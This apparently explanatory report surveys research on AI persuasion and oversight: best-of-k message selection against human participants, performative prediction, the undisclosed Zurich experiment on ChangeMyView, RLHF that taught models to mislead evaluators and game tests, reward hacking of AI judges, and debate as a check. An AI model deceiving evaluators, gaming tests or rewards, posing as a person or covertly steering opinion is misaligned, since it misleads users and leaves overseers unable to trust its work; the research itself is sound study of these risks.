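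*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) turns selective truth-telling into a game. A persuader wants a target to choose proposal A. The target initially prefers C but would prefer B with full information. To win, the persuader has to reveal two particular facts and hold back others. In one round about AI policy, the persuader could reveal that A would speed up development, which the target wanted, and that C would reduce safety, but had to keep quiet about B, which would have increased both development speed and public trust. Everything the target hears is true, so a truthfulness check on each message would find nothing wrong, even though the target ends up with a proposal they would reject if they knew all the facts.

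### Can a system persuade well but forecast badly?

Moore and colleagues designed the game to test whether OpenAI's o3 model could work out what a target knew and wanted, and then act on it. Persuaders could see this information in some rounds but had to ask for it or infer it in others. The targets were a program that responded only to relevant facts, people playing a role with assigned preferences, or people acting on their own preferences. The table shows how often each persuader succeeded.

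| Target | Information about the target | o3 | Human persuaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational program | Hidden | 6% | 29% |
| Rational program | Visible | 65% | 22% |
| People playing a role | Hidden | 51% | 34% |
| People playing a role | Visible | 66% | 35% |
| People with their own preferences | Hidden | 43% | 37% |
| People with their own preferences | Visible | 94% | 54% |

With the information hidden, o3 did no better against the program than revealing facts at random. It still persuaded people about as often as human persuaders did, and its apparent lead among role-players could be chance. It rarely asked people who used their own preferences about themselves, and instead gave them about five facts per game, twice as many as human persuaders did. The researchers calculated that the same messages would have persuaded the rational program in only 12% of those games, compared with o3's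 actual success rate of 66% across both conditions.

The figures for people with their own preferences are uncertain. The 94% comes from 18 games, and the researchers excluded more than half of all trials in that experiment, mostly because targets' first choices did not match the preferences they had stated. The game tests planning and questioning as well as forecasting, so o3 might fail it yet forecast well if asked directly. The results still suggest that a system can persuade people without working out what each of them knows and wants.

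The selection formula helps explain how this is possible, because it gives only the gain from choosing among candidates, which is added to their average effect. A fluent writer with plenty of relevant facts can have a high average effect without knowing which of their messages works best. The political practitioners whom Broockman and colleagues studied may be in this position, since most of them helped develop messages but could barely predict which would persuade.

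Trial and error can also replace forecasting. Klenk's website owner never predicts which page design will sell most, because the software tries them all. The Old Bailey prosecutors learned from the juror's reactions, without separately forecasting which argument would work. So a low score on a forecasting test is poor evidence that a system can't persuade.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

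The forecasts discussed so far are private and affect people only through the choice of message. A published forecast can also affect people directly, which researchers call performative prediction. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces the problem back to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that economic forecasts could not be reliable because an authoritative forecast changes how people behave. Some forecasts are self-fulfilling, as when a website displays a video prominently because it predicts a visitor will like it, and the visitor clicks. Others are self-defeating, as when drivers hear that a road is clear and fill it.

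Suppose a newspaper forecasts what share of residents will support a lower speed limit, and some residents like to be on the winning side. If the forecast is *ŷ*, actual support turns out to be

*R*(*ŷ*) = 30% + 0.4*ŷ*.

A forecast of 50% support comes true. Forecasting 80% instead raises support to 62%, which makes the forecast wrong but adds 12 percentage points. In the 1950s, Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon showed that at least one forecast will come true whenever the outcome is a continuous function of the forecast, meaning that a small change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump.

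If residents responded more sharply to forecasts near 50%, a forecast of 20% might come true if published, and so might a forecast of 80%. The newspaper could then choose the outcome by choosing which forecast to publish, and its record for accuracy would be perfect either way.

*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proved that a forecaster can always find calibrated forecasts efficiently, even if outcomes jump in response to them. But these forecasts may be useless. Suppose people change their minds with exactly the probability they are told. Telling everyone 50% is then perfectly calibrated but has a Brier score of 0.25, no better than guessing. Telling everyone either 0% or 100% has a perfect score of 0, because people do as the forecast predicts.

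Rewarding a forecaster for accuracy can therefore also reward influence. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note that a model can predict well by learning how people currently behave or by changing their behaviour so that they become easier to predict. They call the latter "steering", although nobody has to pick a conclusion in advance. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) cautions against treating performative prediction as another name for Goodhart's law. In the over-optimisation examples, the score became a worse guide to true quality while that quality stayed the same, whereas here the forecast changes the behaviour it is supposed to predict.

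A private predictor used for best-of-*k* selection can create a similar loop. Once it starts choosing the messages, new data come mainly from messages it scored highly, so retraining is unlikely to correct its errors about the ones it rejected. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a model to an echo chamber when it looks optimal on data it helped to produce. A campaign can reduce the problem by choosing some messages at random. That remedy isn't available when the forecast itself influences people, as it might if a panel saw a prediction of its verdict before deliberating.

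## What happened when a predictor was used to choose the messages?

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) tested whether a predictor can be used to steer people. Simon describes these experiments. More than 42,000 British adults took part, some several times, and gave 76,977 responses. The experiments covered 707 political positions and 19 language models, the newest from spring 2025.

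Each participant read a position, for example that Britain should cut its carbon emissions to zero by 2050 even if food, fuel and housing cost more, and rated their support from 0 to 100. They rated it again after talking to a model that had instructions to persuade them without revealing that aim. They could end the conversation after two turns, but the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes. A control group talked to a model about a harmless topic, such as dogs or digital books. Participants had agreed beforehand that they might talk to an AI, and the researchers explained the study's purpose afterwards.

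### A predictor behind every reply

The researchers built their predictor from 56,283 conversations in the first of three studies. They cut each conversation off after every turn and trained a version of GPT-4o to predict, from the exchange so far, how persuasive the whole conversation would be. They also trained it to predict what the person would write next, whether they would give the latest message a thumbs-up, and how they would rate the conversation for qualities such as enjoyment and empathy. These extra tasks were meant to stop the predictor from relying on accidental patterns in its training data.

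Each time the person wrote something, the persuading model drafted 12 replies in the second study and 20 in the third. The predictor scored the drafts, and the person saw only the one with the highest score. This is called best-of-*k* selection. The participants who got selected replies were chosen at random.

The researchers also trained two open models (models whose weights anyone can download) to imitate how the persuader wrote in the most persuasive quarter of conversations. These were the conversations in which people had moved furthest towards the model's position, after adjusting for each person's starting view and background.

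### What selection gained

The table shows each model's persuasive effect, in points, with and without selection. The Llama models are open and are shown here without the imitation training. The rest are commercial.

| Model | Drafts per reply | Without selection | With selection | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12 | 5.93 | 8.97 | +3.04 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 12 | 7.64 | 9.76 | +2.12 |
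| GPT-3.5 | 12 | 8.38 | 8.09 | −0.29 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 12 | 8.55 | 8.40 | −0.15 |
| GPT-4.5 | 12 | 11.44 | 11.50 | +0.06 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 20 | 8.62 | 8.89 | +0.27 |
| Grok-3 | 20 | 9.05 | 9.66 | +0.61 |
| GPT-4.5 | 20 | 10.51 | 11.78 | +1.27 |
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 20 | 11.76 | 12.74 | +0.98 |

Across the open models, selection added 2.32 points, which is very unlikely to be due to chance. If the gains from seven choices add up, each choice added about a third of a point. A predictor with a correlation of 0.3 would achieve that, by the selection formula, if the drafts' effects had a standard deviation of about 0.7 points.

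Selection helped the smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, the most. The model has 8 billion parameters, few enough to run on a laptop, and selection made it 51% more persuasive, about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that people with limited computing resources could build highly persuasive systems this way. That conclusion may be premature, because only the model that wrote the drafts was small. The predictor that chose between them was a version of GPT-4o trained on tens of thousands of conversations with paid participants. Somebody without those resources would need a cheaper predictor that selects as well.

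Commercial models gained much less, 0.63 points on average. The second study found no gain for them, and the third found a gain of 0.80 points. Going from 12 drafts to 20 should increase the gain by only about 15%, but the margins of error are wide enough that chance could explain the rest of the difference between the studies.

The researchers suggest that commercial models write more consistent drafts, which leaves the predictor less to choose between. A lack of training data from these models is a poor explanation, because the August 2024 version of GPT-4o supplied a large share of the training conversations and still gained almost nothing.

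The experiment may understate how much selecting messages can increase persuasion. Each conversation followed one randomly assigned strategy, such as telling stories or citing evidence, and all the drafts used that strategy. The predictor therefore couldn't select a message with a different strategy that would have worked better on the person being persuaded.

Imitating successful conversations added only 0.26 points, which could be chance. One likely reason is that ratings fluctuate and some people are easily persuaded, so many of the "successful" conversations were probably ordinary ones that happened to end well. The predictor also learned from unsuccessful conversations, which would have helped it distinguish good replies from lucky ones.

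Selection was also not the most powerful influence that the researchers measured:

| Change | Added effect in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Selecting replies, open models | 2.32 (1.89 to 2.75) |
| Selecting replies, commercial models | 0.63 (0.21 to 1.05) |
| Imitating successful conversations | 0.26 (−0.17 to 0.69) |
| Using personal information | 0.43 (0.22 to 0.64) |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, compared with telling it only to be persuasive | 2.29 (1.84 to 2.75) |
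| Training a model with ten times the computing power | 1.59 (1.07 to 2.13) |
| Using GPT-4o from March 2025 in place of August 2024 | 3.50 (2.91 to 4.09) |

The last row compares two versions of one commercial model. OpenAI's changes between them, which outsiders can't inspect, raised persuasion by more than a predictor built for that purpose did.

When the researchers contacted some participants again a month later, those who had talked to GPT-4o had kept between 36% and 42% of the original shift. But this follow-up was part of the first study, before the predictor existed, so it doesn't show whether the extra points gained by using the predictor to choose messages would last.

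### How much personal information added

The researchers supplied personal information in three ways. In the first study, the model's instructions included the person's starting view and the reasons they had given for it. Later, the researchers also added facts such as age, party and education to the conversations the models learned to imitate and to the predictor's inputs. Across all three methods, personal information added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5, and no single method added more than 1 point.

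This estimate is far more precise than Salvi and colleagues', and it rules out a large average benefit from the kinds of personalisation that Hackenburg and colleagues tried. However, a company with years of someone's messages would have much more information about that person to use.

The predictor may have made better use of personal information than the persuading models did, but the evidence is weak. When the predictor chose replies for the open models, the information added about 0.9 points, compared with 0.25 or less without selection. This would fit the success of Tappin and colleagues, whose model also learned from measured responses which messages suit which people. But the difference is within the margin of error, and when the predictor chose replies for commercial models in the third study, the information added only 0.35 points, which could itself be due to chance.

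### More claims, and fewer of them accurate

To study what the models told people, the researchers had GPT-4o extract all 466,769 checkable claims from the conversations. A version of GPT-4o with web search then rated each claim's accuracy from 0, completely inaccurate, to 100. The researchers counted a claim as accurate if it scored above 50, and 81% did. For a sample of 198 messages, the automated ratings had a correlation of 0.84 with those of two professional fact-checkers.

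Using the predictor to choose messages lowered the share of accurate claims from the open models by 2.22 percentage points. The declines for commercial models were smaller and could be due to chance. The predictor's training did not reward truth, so it could select a false draft if it predicted that the draft would persuade people. Imitation, by contrast, raised the share of accurate claims by 4.89 percentage points while leaving persuasion about the same.

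Hackenburg and colleagues attribute much of the models' success to information density, the number of checkable claims in a conversation. Telling the models to use facts and evidence produced the most claims and persuaded people most. Across the strategies, each additional claim was associated with 0.30 points of extra persuasion. Two strategies from psychology, appealing to the person's moral values and listening to their views at length before arguing, did worse than simply telling the model to be persuasive.

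These results seem to conflict with the patterns on ChangeMyView, where Nabhani and colleagues linked stories to deltas and Freeborn and colleagues found that appeals to evidence were associated with failure. Hackenburg and colleagues assigned the strategies at random, so their study is better evidence of causation. But they tested only stories told by language models, and the storytelling instruction had the model describe a nonexistent person it had supposedly spoken to online recently. A human challenger with a true story might be more persuasive.

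The number of claims also explains little of the gain from using the predictor. Selection added 1.15 claims to the average conversation with an open model. At 0.30 points per claim, they account for about 0.35 of the 2.32 points gained. The 0.30 figure comes from comparing strategies and may not carry over exactly, but the true figure would have to be nearly seven times as large to explain the whole gain. The predictor probably scored replies higher mainly for some other quality, such as how well they answered the person's own reasons.

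### Did the falsehoods do the persuading?

The most persuasive models and instructions tended to produce the least accurate claims. When told to use evidence, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, and 62% of them were accurate. With other instructions, it made fewer than 10, and 78% were accurate. False claims might be especially persuasive, or a model that has to produce so many claims might get a larger share of them wrong.

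The researchers tested the first explanation by telling Llama 3.1 405B to make up evidence whenever that would work better than the truth. The share of inaccurate claims was 2.51 percentage points higher than under the ordinary instruction to use evidence, and the persuasive effect was 0.73 points lower, a difference within the margin of error. Across all the conditions in their experiments, the researchers also found no sign that more false claims went with more persuasion, after adjusting for the total number of claims.

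Both findings suggest that the falsehoods were a by-product of producing more information and did not cause the extra persuasion. But the test with invented evidence is weak. The instruction to lie made only about one more claim in 40 inaccurate, so even very persuasive falsehoods would hardly have changed the result. The effect of imitation is also useful evidence because it shows that a model's claims can become more accurate without any measurable loss of persuasion.

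People hear the false claims whether or not those claims help persuade them. The researchers used a statistical model to pick the 500 conversations whose combination of AI model, instructions and other conditions it predicted would be most persuasive. Participants in these conversations moved by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 across all conditions, and those who had started out opposed moved by 26.1. The conversations contained an average of 22.5 claims, of which 30% were inaccurate, or nearly seven false claims per conversation, compared with about one in a typical conversation.

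If these conversations lasted the usual nine minutes, participants heard a new claim every 24 seconds. Few people could check claims that quickly, so even when a conversation looks like rational persuasion, participants may be taking the facts and evidence on trust.

### Practising on a simulated person

A model of how people behave can also be used to train a system to influence them. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) trained a neural network on people's choices in simple games. They then trained a second network to steer the first, and tested the second on real people.

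In one game, people chose repeatedly between two options, each of which sometimes gave a reward. Before every choice, the second network set which options would give a reward, but it had to give both the same number of rewards over the whole game. People chose the network's target option about 70% of the time, compared with the 50% that equal rewards would suggest. The network achieved this mainly by placing the other option's rewards in rounds when it predicted the person would not choose that option, so the person didn't see them. In another game, people had to press a key for one symbol and hold back for another. The network arranged the order of the symbols so that people made almost 25% more mistakes.

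The players in these games heard no arguments, and a habit of picking one button is very different from a political opinion. But the experiment does show that a system can learn to steer people by practising entirely on a model of them. That model was trained on records of people playing the same games, which probably explains much of the system's success.

Simulated readers are often not grounded in people's measured reactions. Wei and colleagues' Old Bailey prosecutors moved a language-model juror by as much as 86 points. Hackenburg and colleagues' predictor, which had learned from people's measured reactions, added 2 or 3 points at best when they tested it on people. These results don't fairly compare the two methods, because the prosecutors went through training while the predictor only chose among drafts. Even so, a large gain with a simulated reader will probably be much smaller with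 real readers.

Training a model directly on records of what moved people does not always help either. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) got nearly the reverse of Hackenburg and colleagues' result. They first trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on conspiracy websites, which made it stop refusing requests to be persuasive, and then on a collection of persuasive arguments. Finally, they paired arguments for the same claim and trained the model to favour the one that had moved its readers further.

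The researchers showed 835 Americans texts on ten political issues. Each participant read either texts written by one model or a set of neutral texts. Training on persuasive arguments increased the average change in attitude by 73% compared with the model trained only on conspiracy websites. The last stage, which used data on what had persuaded people, added almost nothing.

The difference may come from the training data. The last stage reused the arguments from the stage before, so it gave the model little new to learn from, and a model just trained on conspiracy websites had more to learn from good examples than an ordinary chatbot would. The last stage also changed the model once for all readers, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues' predictor chose a reply for each person at each turn.

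Some of the results are also odd. GPT-4's texts moved people no further than neutral ones did, although a single 200-word message from GPT-4o moved people by 6.1 points in Hackenburg and colleagues' first study. In a follow-up analysis by Dalmiere and colleagues, GPT-4's texts did better than the neutral ones at each of the three starting attitudes examined, which does not fit their own averages. Their study is therefore weak evidence against the value of predictors.

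### The secret experiment on ChangeMyView

Everyone in these experiments had agreed to take part. Between November 2024 and March 2025, a University of Zurich team tested AI persuasion on ChangeMyView users without their consent. The team wrote in its draft, *Can AI Change Your View* (2025), that it ran the study because it feared malicious actors could use language models to manipulate public opinion on a large scale.

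*Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* (Willison, 2025) notes that the team posted replies from dozens of accounts without disclosing that AI had written them, though researchers reviewed the replies before posting them. According to Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments*, one language model used a poster's Reddit history to infer their gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation. The model writing the reply then received these guesses along with the post. In some replies, the AI accounts posed as a survivor of sexual assault, a trauma counsellor, or a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

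The forum's moderators announced the experiment in late April 2025 and called it "psychological manipulation". They pointed out that the forum bans bots and requires users to disclose AI-written comments. They also complained to the university and asked the researchers not to publish. Reddit banned the accounts. Its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and said the company would make formal legal demands.

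The researchers answered that a university ethics committee had approved the work. They argued that the study was low-risk, that its benefits substantially outweighed its risks, and that it could help communities protect themselves against malicious uses of AI.

The university told 404 Media that the ethics committee had warned the researchers that the experiment would be "exceptionally challenging" and had recommended changes (*Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers who conducted secret AI experiment*). The committee's decisions were not legally binding, however. The university stood by its approval of the study but gave the principal investigator a warning, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025).

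The researchers then decided not to publish. The university told Research Live that they did so "of their own accord" (*Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*). The committee said it would review such studies more strictly and coordinate with online communities before experiments begin. Swissinfo reported that a data-protection official was concerned about the profiling of Reddit users, which may have broken the law.

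### What the Zurich numbers can support

The Decoder reported that the AI accounts posted 1,783 comments and received 137 deltas. That success rate, 7.7%, is more than seven times the rate of about 1% that *The language of opinion change on social media* reports for all comments in social and political threads. It is close to the 7% that the paper reports for comments that the poster answered.

Neither comparison is fair. The pool of all comments includes questions and passing remarks, while the AI accounts were presumably trying to persuade every time. Counting only answered comments favours the human users, because it leaves out the comments that got no response. The researchers also chose which posts to reply to and when, and Tan and colleagues found that early challengers win far more deltas than late ones.

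A good test would have randomly assigned suitable posts to receive an AI reply or not, then counted how many posters in each group gave a delta to anyone. The reported total doesn't allow that comparison. Some of the 137 posters might have changed their minds anyway after reading somebody else's reply.

A poster who gives a delta to an account posing as a trauma counsellor may be responding to the claimed experience more than to the argument. The total doesn't separate the effect of good writing from the effects of tailoring and lying about who was speaking. Under El-Sayed and colleagues' ranking, the lying is far riskier than the tailoring.

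The AI replies plausibly did well, since in the controlled experiments of *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI systems were more persuasive than even champion debaters. But the Zurich figures are not a sound basis for estimating how much better AI is than people, because the team withheld its results and others can't check them. The posters also had no chance to refuse or to withdraw their data, which is a reason not to treat the study as a model for later ones even if its numbers were sound.

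The episode is better evidence about whether AI accounts can be concealed. A university team ran them for about four months on a closely moderated forum with 3.8 million members, without the moderators' knowledge. Lee said that Reddit had detected many of the accounts, but the team still posted nearly 1,800 comments.

Kalla (2026) studied covert persuasion with a proper comparison group in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. The study randomly assigned participants to an ordinary chatbot or to one that quietly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the topic came up. After eight weeks, the covert arguments had moved opinion by the equivalent of about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. Kalla's chatbot had to wait for the topic to arise, while the posters on ChangeMyView had asked strangers to argue with them, so this result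 doesn't show that the Zurich accounts changed few minds.

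## Can forecasts of human deliberation help oversee AI without steering the overseers?

A person may need hours to trace the sources behind an AI system's summary of a scientific field, and no developer can pay for that much work on each of the millions of outputs in a training run. Developers therefore rely heavily on quick judgements, which are unreliable when an answer looks right at first glance but isn't. A model could instead forecast what people would conclude if they had time to think, and developers could use the forecasts to train an AI system or check its work.

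In his 2017 talk *Predicting Slow Judgment*, Evans described an AI agent that takes whichever action people would rate highest after a slow judgement, such as five days of thought. He warned that an agent trained on signals that are easy to collect, like quick ratings or advertising revenue, may do well at first, but its actions will eventually diverge from what people would approve of on reflection. Ought, a research organisation that worked with Evans at Oxford, writes on its project page *Predicting Slow Judgments* that the forecasts should stay well calibrated in unfamiliar situations. A system could then ask a person or take a safe action when its forecast of the human verdict was too uncertain.

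### The first attempt

*Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues, 2018) tested the idea on two tasks. In the first, without looking anything up, people estimated whether, for example, a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kg. Each person gave a probability after 15 seconds, then had another minute to revise it, then another three minutes. In the second, people judged whether a politician's statement was true, and could search the web. This task allowed 30, 90 and 360 seconds. The researchers collected 18,577 judgements on the first task and 7,974 on the second.

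The algorithms learned from a mix of quick and slow judgements, then had to forecast each person's final probability. The table shows the average squared difference between forecast and judgement, so lower is better.

| Forecast | Estimation | Political statements |
|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.138 | 0.137 |
| Best algorithm, all training data | 0.098 | 0.123 |
| Best algorithm, 97% of slow judgements removed | 0.112 | 0.127 |
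| The true answer, with certainty | 0.216 | 0.242 |

The best algorithm's error was 29% lower than that of always guessing 50% on the estimation task, but only 10% lower on political statements. With almost all the slow judgements removed, it kept roughly two-thirds of that improvement, so quick judgements did help to forecast slow ones. Such a model predicts people's judgements, and people hedge and make mistakes. As the last row shows, a forecaster who gave every correct answer with certainty would therefore have done worse than one who always said 50%.

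An algorithm that ignored the question's wording and the person's identity had the lowest error on both tasks when given all the training data. It relied on other people's judgements of the same question, so it is useless for questions nobody has answered yet, including those raised by an AI system's new outputs.

Evans and colleagues blame their dataset for much of this. The slow judgements, which took at most about four minutes on one task and eight on the other, differed less from the quick ones than they had hoped. Half the participants answered five questions or fewer, so real differences between people were hard to tell from noise. Each task had fewer than 2,500 questions, too few for the language models of the time to learn which ones people find difficult. The project therefore provides little evidence about whether anyone can forecast what a person would conclude after five days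 of thought.

### Simulating a deliberation

Today's language models can read a new question, which removes one of those obstacles, and they can also simulate the people who are deliberating. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) compared such simulations with a 2017 South Korean poll in which a panel of citizens studied and debated whether to finish building two nuclear reactors. Each of six models simulated 498 citizens based on real respondents' age, sex, province, occupation and party. The simulated citizens read summaries of both sides and then debated in groups of six.

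| Share in favour of resuming construction | Real panel | Six models |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 57% | 29% to 89% |
| After reading the material | 59% | 34% to 63% |
| After deliberating | 59% | 31% to 49% |

All six simulations ended with a majority for halting construction, while the real panel favoured resuming it. The simulated discussion also had little effect. When Jang and colleagues kept the simulated citizens from seeing one another's contributions, the final shares differed by at most 9 points from those after a debate. Real participants seem to respond more to each other. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) analysed three deliberative polls and found that support voiced in discussion strongly predicted changes of opinion, especially when speakers justified their views well.

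The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, since the real session lasted three days and included experts and moderators. But Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, found a similar weakness on a logic puzzle. Shao replayed the discussions of 100 human groups, giving each simulated member a real participant's initial answer. In the fairest comparisons, the simulated groups reached full consensus 34 to 44 percentage points more often than the human groups, and their consensus did not track accuracy. An overseer who relied on simulated agreement to predict whether people would agree, or to judge whether an answer was right, could be badly misled.

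### How the reward for a verdict becomes a reward for influence

Even a perfect forecast can lead to steering. Suppose an AI system answers a question and writes the explanation that judges read. Its reward is a predictor's forecast of the share of judges who will approve.

| | Plain explanation | Most persuasive explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 70% | 75% |
| Wrong answer | 40% | 85% |

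If the explanation has to be plain, the right answer earns more. If the system can choose the explanation, it earns most by giving the wrong answer persuasively. Writing *V*(*a*, *m*) for the forecast approval of answer *a* with explanation *m*, and *m*₀ for the plain explanation, the reward has two parts:

*V*(*a*, *m*) = *V*(*a*, *m*₀) + [*V*(*a*, *m*) − *V*(*a*, *m*₀)].

The first part is the score the answer would get without one-sided arguments. The part in brackets is the number of points added by changing the judges. For the persuasive wrong answer, the first part is 40 points and the part in brackets is 45.

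As with the Old Bailey prosecutors, training favours whatever scores well. Being right may be the easiest way to score well when the system can find the right answer, but when it can't, it can only improve its explanation. The judges then approve more wrong answers, and if developers retrain the predictor on those verdicts, it learns to forecast them correctly and its accuracy stays high. A better predictor wouldn't solve this problem, though it would solve the over-optimisation problem described earlier, in which high scores come from the predictor's mistakes.

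Evans and colleagues' algorithms couldn't influence the answers they predicted. People saw the same question about the blue whale whatever the algorithm forecast, so it could score well only by matching their answers. If the forecaster also chose what people read, rewarding accuracy could again reward influence. Keeping the reading the same doesn't remove all influence once developers use the forecast as a reward, because the judges still have to see the answer, and training can favour answers that look plausible.

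### Training on approval

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) found this failure in ordinary training. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually means training a reward model to imitate people's ratings and then training a language model to score highly on it. In the study, one small model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and another wrote computer programs. People then had three minutes to evaluate each answer, with the passage in front of them, or ten minutes to evaluate each program.

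| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong outputs that people accepted, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general chatbot ratings | 9.4 | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, passing the two simplest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The share of correct outputs barely changed. The model trained to answer questions invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The model trained to write programs produced code that was harder to read but passed the few simple tests people tried. In one example, its program passed 27% of the full set of tests, compared with 58% for the untrained model's program, but only the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote.

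The first reward model in the table is close to what Evans proposed, because it learned from people who had no time limit. Forecasting unhurried judgements was evidently not enough to protect the evaluators. But the people it learned from could not read the passages, and the final evaluators had three minutes for a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Wen and colleagues did not test whether people with both the passage and plenty of time would have caught the errors. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses a similar process, in which people's preferences produce a biased reward that trains a model to agree with users too readily.

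### Adding an opponent

Another 2024 study, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues), seems to show the opposite. Two copies of a language model argued for different answers to a question about a story. The judges could not read the story, but a tool marked which of the debaters' quotations were genuine. For comparison, other judges questioned a single "consultant", a model that argued for one answer, which was right half the time.

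| Judges | No help | Consultant | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

The researchers then made the debaters and consultants more persuasive, partly by best-of-*k* selection from up to 16 drafts. The judges' answers became more accurate as the debaters grew more persuasive, but less accurate as the consultants did. Language models judged both weaker and stronger persuaders, while people judged only a strong debater and a strong consultant, so the evidence that more persuasive debaters improve accuracy comes from AI judges.

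An opponent changes what persuasion earns. Khan and colleagues rated the debaters on the Elo scale, familiar from chess. If the debater defending the right answer has rating *E*₁ and the other has *E*₂, the chance that the judge chooses correctly is

1 / (1 + 10^((*E*₂ − *E*₁)/400)).

A 100-point advantage for the right answer gives 64% accuracy and a 200-point advantage gives 76%. If both debaters become more persuasive by the same amount, accuracy doesn't change. It rises only if persuasive skill helps the right side more. That happened in these debates, presumably because the story contained more good evidence for the right answer and each debater could expose the other's weak points. A consultant has no opponent to rebut it, so getting better at persuading judges of wrong answers only lowers accuracy. Khan and colleagues suggest that consultants arguing for wrong answers also had more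 room to improve, since ordinary training had already made the models good at defending correct ones.

Khan and colleagues' experiment also differs from Wen and colleagues' in other ways, including its tool for checking quotations and its use of selection instead of training. But Khan and colleagues' consultants had the same tool as the debaters and the same 900-word limit on transcripts, so the contrast between the two groups is fairly good evidence that having an opponent made the difference.

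### Does the opponent still help?

Selecting among 16 drafts puts much less pressure on a judge than training does. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model on maths problems using the approval of a weaker AI judge. Without a critic, the model's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. Adding a critic, rewarded for the share of the judge's votes against the solution, raised the peak to 74.7% and prevented the decline. Training directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%. The stability matters more than the 2 extra points, because developers who don't know the right answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

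The critic could also exploit the judge. In early runs without a word limit, its critiques grew much longer and it won on almost every problem, apparently because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but they can stop a critic from explaining a subtle error.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested when a critic helps an AI judge. The critic helped in three of five pairings of models on programming and logic problems. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and after the critique the judge checked less and tended to report what each side claimed. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but developers could test for both conditions before relying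 on a critic.

Evidence from people is more mixed than the headline results suggest. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people about unfamiliar science and technology before and after they read an AI debate. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, while in a group that had a single adviser instead, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%. But the debate group began below chance, so some of its gain could have come from unsure people guessing again, which would move accuracy towards 50%. The percentages imply groups of about 92 and 80 people, so the 9-point gap between the final scores could also be due to chance. Debate brought no clear gain for most of the AI judges tested, and one small open model's accuracy dropped from 72.3% to 47.5%.

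Debate also leaves room for rhetoric. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 369 people read debates about who was guilty in a detective story. The researchers rewrote one side's speeches to use more jargon, more words, a fallacy or an early framing of the case. These changes shifted verdicts towards that side by 8.6 points on average (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether it was accusing the culprit or an innocent suspect. The researchers had kept only rewrites that swayed at least one of six language-model judges towards that side and none away from it. This screening is a mild form of steering by prediction, but the experiment had no group of unscreened rewrites to show how much the screening contributed to the shift.

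Liu and colleagues left the other side's speeches unchanged, so the opponent couldn't point out the fallacy or the padding. A debater who could respond might have reduced the effect. The result still shows that an opposing case alone doesn't cancel a rhetorical advantage.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), language models playing people with particular backgrounds and beliefs about COVID-19 judged debates with 78.5% accuracy, compared with 70.1% for the people themselves. Such models may be useful judges, but a model that is right more often than the people it represents is not forecasting their verdicts faithfully. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) reports that models argue more persuasively for positions they already hold, which favours the truth only when those positions are correct.

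### Finding common ground with a predictor

Oversight may also require groups of people to agree on what an AI system should do. The Habermas Machine uses predicted approval to help groups find a shared position. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested it in discussions of social and political issues in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. Members of a group write down their opinions, and a language model drafts statements that might express a common view. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) explains that a reward model predicts how far participants will endorse each draft. The members then criticise the selected statement, and the machine revises it.

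The experiments had 5,734 participants. More than 56% preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators, and groups often ended up closer together. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) notes that the first statements weighted majority and minority views in proportion to their size, while the revised ones gave minority views somewhat more weight.

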